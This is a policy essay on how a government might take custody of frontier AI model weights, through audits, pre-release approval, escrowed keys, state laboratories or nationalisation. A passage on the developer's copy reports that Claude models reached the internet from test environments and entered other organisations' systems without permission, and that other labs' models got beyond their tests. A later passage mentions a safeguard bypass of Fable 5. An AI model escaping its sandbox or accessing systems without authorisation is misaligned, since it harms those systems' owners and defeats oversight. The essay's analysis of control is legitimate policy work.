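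A state needs little more than a copy of the file and working machines to keep an AI model doing what it did in 2026. This is enough for some jobs. A model that translates captured documents well will still do so in five years, unless the language or subject matter changes a great deal. It is not enough for cyber operations, because defenders and adversaries may both have something better than the state's copy within months.

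A state that wants to stay ahead therefore needs a steady supply of new models, and weapons programmes offer ways to secure one. In 2006 the Air Force was trying to include priced options in its contracts, which would let it buy data rights later at a price agreed in advance. A similar option could cover the weights of a developer's next three models. When the Army was choosing a supplier for a Stryker weapon, it gave higher marks to bidders that offered more data rights, and it got a complete set of drawings. The Department of War could do the same with AI developers while several of them have comparable models and want its business.

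The Navy's licence for the F/A-18 fighter has an even more useful clause. The main contractor has the first right to do certain work on the aircraft, but if it refuses, the government may give the technical data to another company. An equivalent clause for AI would give the developer the first right to retrain its model and let the state bring in someone else if it declined. This would answer the question that the August 2025 guide left open. However, a developer like Anthropic would probably refuse to sign, because the clause would let the department retrain the model for the uses the company had excluded. Developers would also fear that their weights would end up with a competitor.

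None of these clauses can make a developer keep producing good models. If the best developers refused to sell to the state, it could keep a current open-weight model instead. This would be cheap, but the best open-weight models are now Chinese, and the state would depend on others to keep publishing new ones.

Otherwise the laboratory would have to train its own model. The Biden administration's abandoned export rule set its threshold at 10^26 training operations. If each of Venado's accelerators sustained 400 trillion operations a second, Venado would take about three years to reach that threshold and could do no weapons research in the meantime. A larger computer would solve that problem, but the laboratory would still lack the training data and the people who know how to use it, and it would have to repeat the whole effort for each new generation of models.

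If a model's value lies in being ahead of others, a state that holds the model but can't produce its successor probably keeps that value for only months. The state can keep its own data and tests for much longer and use them with whichever model comes next. Toh and Mullins want the government to keep buying commercial technology but rebuild its ability to develop and maintain these data systems in particular, even if this costs more at first.

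## Dealing with the copy the developer keeps

Even if the Department of War learned to maintain a model by itself, the company that made the model would still have a copy. When couriers take a bomb from Pantex, the plant no longer has it. OpenAI, however, kept selling access to o3 after delivering a copy to Los Alamos, so the laboratory did not have exclusive possession of the model.

The developer's copy can matter even when the developer is completely loyal. Suppose the National Security Agency uses a model to find a flaw in a router that a foreign army relies on, and keeps the flaw secret for later. A bank with access to the same model might find the flaw a week later and report it to the manufacturer, whose repair would shut the agency out. Something like this may already have happened with Mythos, since the agency was reportedly looking for weaknesses in Chinese networks while Anthropic's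 selected partners used the model to repair software.

The developer's copy is also in constant use, whereas a warhead in a depot stays inactive until someone arms it. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which their models got beyond the test environment.

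The Cairo Review divides control over a model into custody, the authority to release it, control over access, and the final right to decide. A government can take over some of these and leave the rest with the company. The table lists six possible remedies, starting with the mildest.

| Remedy | Who holds the developer's copy | Who decides on release | Who may use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rules and audits | Developer | Developer | Developer and its customers |
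| Approval before release | Developer | State | Developer, and customers after approval |
| Models made only for the state | Nobody, if the developer deletes it | State | State |
| Shared keys | Developer, in encrypted form | Developer and state together | Anyone both of them approve |
| State laboratory run by a contractor | Contractor, on state machines | State | State, and anyone it permits |
| State title above a threshold | Anyone the state chooses | State | Anyone the state licenses |

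### Security rules and audits

A government could let the developer keep its copy but require it to guard the weights and admit outside inspectors. The inspectors could find out who can log in to the machines that store the weights, whether anyone has copied them, and which employees have used a version without safeguards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at American nuclear power plants, and similar officials could work inside an AI company.

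Federal agencies can write security rules into their contracts, and companies that handle classified information have to meet government standards. But these rules don't obviously cover a commercial model that a company trained with its own money. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, which is much less demanding than letting an inspector in.

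The nearest national measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy leading models should monitor their capabilities and behaviour, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. They should also hire an independent auditor and have a board committee oversee the whole system.

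The accord addresses the risk that a developer's copy of a model acts without anyone's permission. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies said they would work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord does not change custody, because it does not cover who owns a model, who stores its weights or when the state could take them over.

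The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

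Audits are cheap compared with training. A hundred inspectors at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $30 million a year. But the inspectors could come to depend on the developer's own account, as federal officials did at Y-12 before the 2012 break-in. They may also find it hard to tell misuse from ordinary work, because a developer's security staff have good reasons to attack test systems with an unrestricted model, and the logs of a real attack might look much the same at first.

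### Approval before release

The state could also let the developer keep its copy but decide whether anyone else gets access. In the United States this is still mostly voluntary. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing the signing of a similar one. The order rejects a licensing system and instead lets developers volunteer to give the government access to a model for 30 days before release, so that officials can run classified tests. The Cairo Review adds that several AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects this of them.

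The administration kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. Their request seems reasonable, especially after the Anthropic dispute, because outsiders can't judge whether officials treat rival companies alike without seeing the rules.

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter rule for open-weight models, a presumption against publishing the weights of any leading model until independent testers had evaluated it, because nobody can recall weights after publication. The testers would first remove the model's safeguards and fine-tune it on the kind of data an enemy might use.

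In 2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, because officials believed they had learned of a way around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted them. Amazon was an awkward source for the warning, since it hosts Claude, has invested in Anthropic and develops competing models. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review argues that companies and officials improvised the decision and that it is still unclear who had the authority to make it.

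The main drawback of requiring approval is delay. A thirty-day review is about a quarter as long as the four-month lead that closed models have had over open-weight ones in 2026, though a developer can do some of its own testing during the review. If reviews became longer or less predictable, more customers might switch to Chinese open-weight models, whose release the US government cannot delay.

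A release rule also has no effect on a model its developer never releases. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos from the public and could still use the model internally. If AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, the most important copy may be one that only the developer uses.

### Could a model be "born secret"?

Where nuclear weapons information is involved, the government may already have the legal power to stop a release. Information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, "Restricted Data", such as the design of an atomic weapon, is secret from the moment it is created, even if a private person works it out without seeing a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* considers whether the rule could apply to an AI model.

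Zhang and Henderson's main precedent dates from 1979, when the journalist Howard Morland used interviews and public sources to write an article for the magazine The Progressive on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it brought together concepts that nobody had disclosed together before, and a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction against publication. A language model can do something similar when it combines facts from thousands of documents. Zhang and Henderson think a model's bomb-making instructions would very likely count as Restricted Data, even if all the facts in them were public.

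It is harder to say whether a model's weights would be born secret. If a developer publishes a model from which anyone can retrieve a weapon design, the weights, or the part that encodes the design, might be. If the developer keeps the weights and can filter the answers, perhaps only an answer that reveals the design would be born secret. The rule might therefore stop a developer from publishing its model, but it would do little to take away the developer's own copy.

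The law punishes people who communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Developers often warn that future models might help people build weapons, and a court might treat those warnings as evidence of what the developers had reason to believe. But the Progressive case is a weak precedent because the government dropped it after other publications printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the injunction was constitutional.

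The rule is also too narrow and too blunt to serve as a general system of custody. It would not cover a model that could break into every bank in the country, because that has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Yet if a general-purpose model's weights counted as Restricted Data, the developer might be unable to share them even with the cloud company that runs the model, and people who used the model to write tax letters would lose it too. Testing is also difficult, because only someone who already knows a nuclear secret can confirm that a model has found it. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on this problem, and in August 2025 the company announced a filter they had built together to recognise dangerous nuclear questions.

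### Models made only for the state

A developer could train a separate model for the government and agree not to keep or sell it. One reason to want such models comes from Zelikow and colleagues, who argue that governments will need models designed and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm in order to learn what an enemy could build. Companies lack the classified information this work requires and have little reason to do it, since the models are unlikely to be profitable.

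They expect private companies to do most of the work anyway, because public institutions cannot match their money, staff and experience. A company might create a subsidiary for this work, but that would be costly and could make the company harder to manage. The state would have to pay for the training runs and compete with commercial projects for researchers and chips.

They find legal authority in the Defense Production Act, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. They read Title III as letting the President set up such a partnership and force companies to take part. That reading is generous, since Title III mainly provides money for purchases, loans and equipment. Title I, which covers priority orders, gives the President clearer powers to compel companies. Zelikow and colleagues suggest he could use it to claim Nvidia's chips.

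Claude Gov is a partial precedent, because Anthropic makes it only for national security agencies but can presumably keep the weights. A contract could require the developer to delete its copy after delivery, but nobody can prove that a company has deleted every copy of a file.

The model's exclusivity also depends on what makes it dangerous. If it learned from secret recordings of foreign radar, the developer could not reproduce it without the recordings. But if it is a good commercial model that was trained to stop refusing requests, the developer could repeat that training within days on the copy it sells to everyone else.

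### Shared keys and escrow

The state could arrange for the developer's copy to work only with the state's consent, so that it need not trust a promise to delete. The weights would be encrypted, and each side would hold half of the key. A trusted machine could split the key by choosing a random number as the state's half and subtracting it from the key to get the developer's half. Adding the two halves recovers the key. If the machine uses clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round after a maximum, neither half alone reveals anything about the key. The two launch keys of the Jupiter missiles worked on a similar principle.

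A missile needs its keys at most once, but a commercial model runs all day on thousands of machines, each of which needs the key when it starts. If the state approves every request automatically, its half of the key protects very little. If it examines each request, service slows down, and an official who refuses one could cut off hospitals and banks along with the people the state is worried about. Foreign customers might not want to depend on a model that the US government could switch off.

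To lock the developer out, the encryption would also have to be in place during training. Researchers would then need permission to inspect their own unfinished model, which could slow their work. Any flaw in the system would also be serious. In 1993 the American government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two agencies each held half of a spare key. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the part that let the agencies listen. Few people bought the chip, and the government gave up on it.

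Ordinary escrow is easier to arrange, and software buyers have used it for decades. A neutral company would hold a copy of the weights and give it to the state if the developer went bankrupt or withdrew its service. This would have eased the Department of War's fear of losing Claude, but Anthropic would still have its own copy, and there would be another one to guard. No federal statute requires AI developers to accept either system, so the state would have to negotiate for it or ask Congress for a new law.

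### A state laboratory run by a contractor

The state could instead use the same arrangement as at the nuclear laboratories. It would own the computers, the building and the weights, and a contractor would hire the researchers and train the models. The contractor would have no copy of its own unless someone smuggled one out. The state could also replace a contractor that performed badly, as it can at the nuclear sites.

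The closest detailed proposal is *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Under it, the Department of Commerce would sponsor a federally funded research centre, the same legal category as Los Alamos. Existing procurement rules allow this if the department shows that no other source meets its needs, though Congress would have to provide the money. An outside organisation would run the centre and could pay more than the civil service. FAS notes that AI companies often pay people fresh from a doctorate twice the usual federal limit, and senior researchers at least five times that limit.

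This laboratory would mostly test other people's models, so it would not replace the private developers. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. FAS compares the larger version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of $130 million. Recent centres took about 18 months to set up, and developers may replace their best models several times in that period.

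A laboratory that trained leading models would cost much more. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 accelerators for three months, at the rate assumed earlier for Venado's (400 trillion operations a second each). At $30,000 each, the accelerators alone would cost nearly $1 billion, which is only about a twentieth of what the government spends each year on its nuclear site contracts. The laboratory would also have to pay every year for researchers, failed experiments and the next generation of chips.

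Department of Energy scientists are already building a model, Genesis-Science-1, with the private American AI company Arcee, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models*. The department plans to publish the weights so that laboratories, companies and other researchers can adapt them. Publishing the weights is a sensible policy for a scientific tool, but it is the opposite of state custody.

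The department's contract terms do not require exclusive possession either. Fermilab's *Clause H.46* (2026) covers work that the physics laboratory near Chicago and its partners do under one Genesis funding call. It includes weights among the "AI Artifacts" whose ownership and use the partners must settle in a separate agreement. The government gets a permanent but non-exclusive licence to the data that partners deliver. On projects that are not open, a partner can keep data about its model confidential for up to five years, after which the government may use the data without limits.

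The same terms forbid partners from transferring rights or non-public data without approval to organisations controlled by China, Russia and certain other countries. For two years after the project, similar limits apply to other foreign-controlled organisations. But both restrictions exempt free public licences, so a partner can make its work available to any Chinese company without approval by releasing it under an open-source licence.

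A state laboratory would also solve the problem only for its own models. If OpenAI or Anthropic had a better model, the state would have exclusive custody only of the weaker one. The laboratory might fall behind partly because of how its sponsor oversees it. FAS reports concerns that tighter oversight by the Department of Energy has led to micromanagement at the department's research centres.

### State title to the most capable models

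The most severe remedy would give the state ownership of every model above some threshold, no matter who trained it. Congress could base the threshold on the computation used in training or on a test of dangerous abilities. The state could then lease a model back to its developer, as it once leased reactor fuel to power companies.

The President would almost certainly need a new law. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. The Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. Compensation for the leading AI companies' most valuable models could run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

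American politicians have started to discuss such measures. The Cairo Review quotes a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, and describes the bill as an early sign of contingency planning. Trump has shown interest in the government owning shares in leading AI companies, and his administration already owns part of the chip maker Intel. Shares would give the state some of the profits and perhaps a vote, but not custody of any weights.

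The Cairo Review expects Washington to try milder controls first, a process it calls "soft nationalization". The government would first require companies to report on their models and security. It would then require its approval for some training runs and releases, and later bring selected models into secure facilities and direct some of the companies' computing capacity. It would seriously consider a takeover only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred. Zelikow and colleagues want governments to know enough about the most advanced models to decide when to take "extraordinary measures to secure them".

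State ownership would not by itself remove the developer's copy. If the state leased a model back to the company that built it, the company would still hold the weights and its staff would still know how to train another. After Congress gave up the state's title to uranium, it relied on licences to control who held the material. An American law would also not cover the weights of a Chinese model.

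### Who would pay for the models?

Exclusive state control would also threaten the income that pays for the models. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, discussed this during the Anthropic dispute in March 2026. Gruber (2026) quotes his argument that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) explains that he meant this as a description of how states behave, not as an endorsement of the department's conduct.

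In a follow-up essay, Thompson argued that the government is not the main customer of technology companies. A summary of the essay, *Technological Scale and Government Control, Paramount/Netflix/Warner Bros* (2026), contrasts nuclear weapons, which the government funded from the start, with AI, which private companies developed for civilian markets. Thompson still expects the state to demand control of any sufficiently powerful technology, and to use coercion if its money gives it too little influence. He therefore identifies a conflict between the state's demand for control and the civilian market that funds the models, but this does not show that the state will hold back.

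Zelikow and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that if most investment in AI comes from private capital, government revenue probably cannot replace it, so governments have an interest in keeping the companies profitable. They advise against relying too much on nationalisation or blunt coercion. The scale of private investment supports their argument. In early 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest more than $600 billion that year, largely in data centres. This is about thirty times what the government spends on its nuclear site contracts, although many of those data centres also serve customers whose work doesn't involve leading models.

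The state could still pay for some models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, most of it on experiments. Spending has risen since, but a government with a defence budget close to $1 trillion could probably afford one leading laboratory if Congress wanted it. The government would struggle to replace several companies that compete with each other and earn money from millions of users. Those users would also lose tools they rely on, and compensating shareholders would not make up for that loss.

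Alternatively, the state could restrict only the most dangerous versions, much as the Army allows civilian sales of rifle cartridges from Lake City but nobody may sell a warhead. Anthropic has already divided its models in roughly this way, keeping Mythos for selected organisations and selling Fable to the public. A state that took control of Mythos would therefore leave the company with a large source of income. Zelikow and colleagues also suggest long-term contracts, which would let companies invest in government work without depending on each year's budget.

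The Fable 5 dispute shows a weakness in this plan. A user who got past Fable's safeguards might gain access to some of the abilities Anthropic was trying to keep from the public. A state that restricted only Mythos would still have to worry about Fable, and the developer would have the weights of both.

Such a restriction might not need to last long, since open-weight models catch up in cybersecurity within about six to seven months. But customers will probably pay the most for a new model during those months, so the state could compensate the developer for lost sales. That should cost far less than buying the company.
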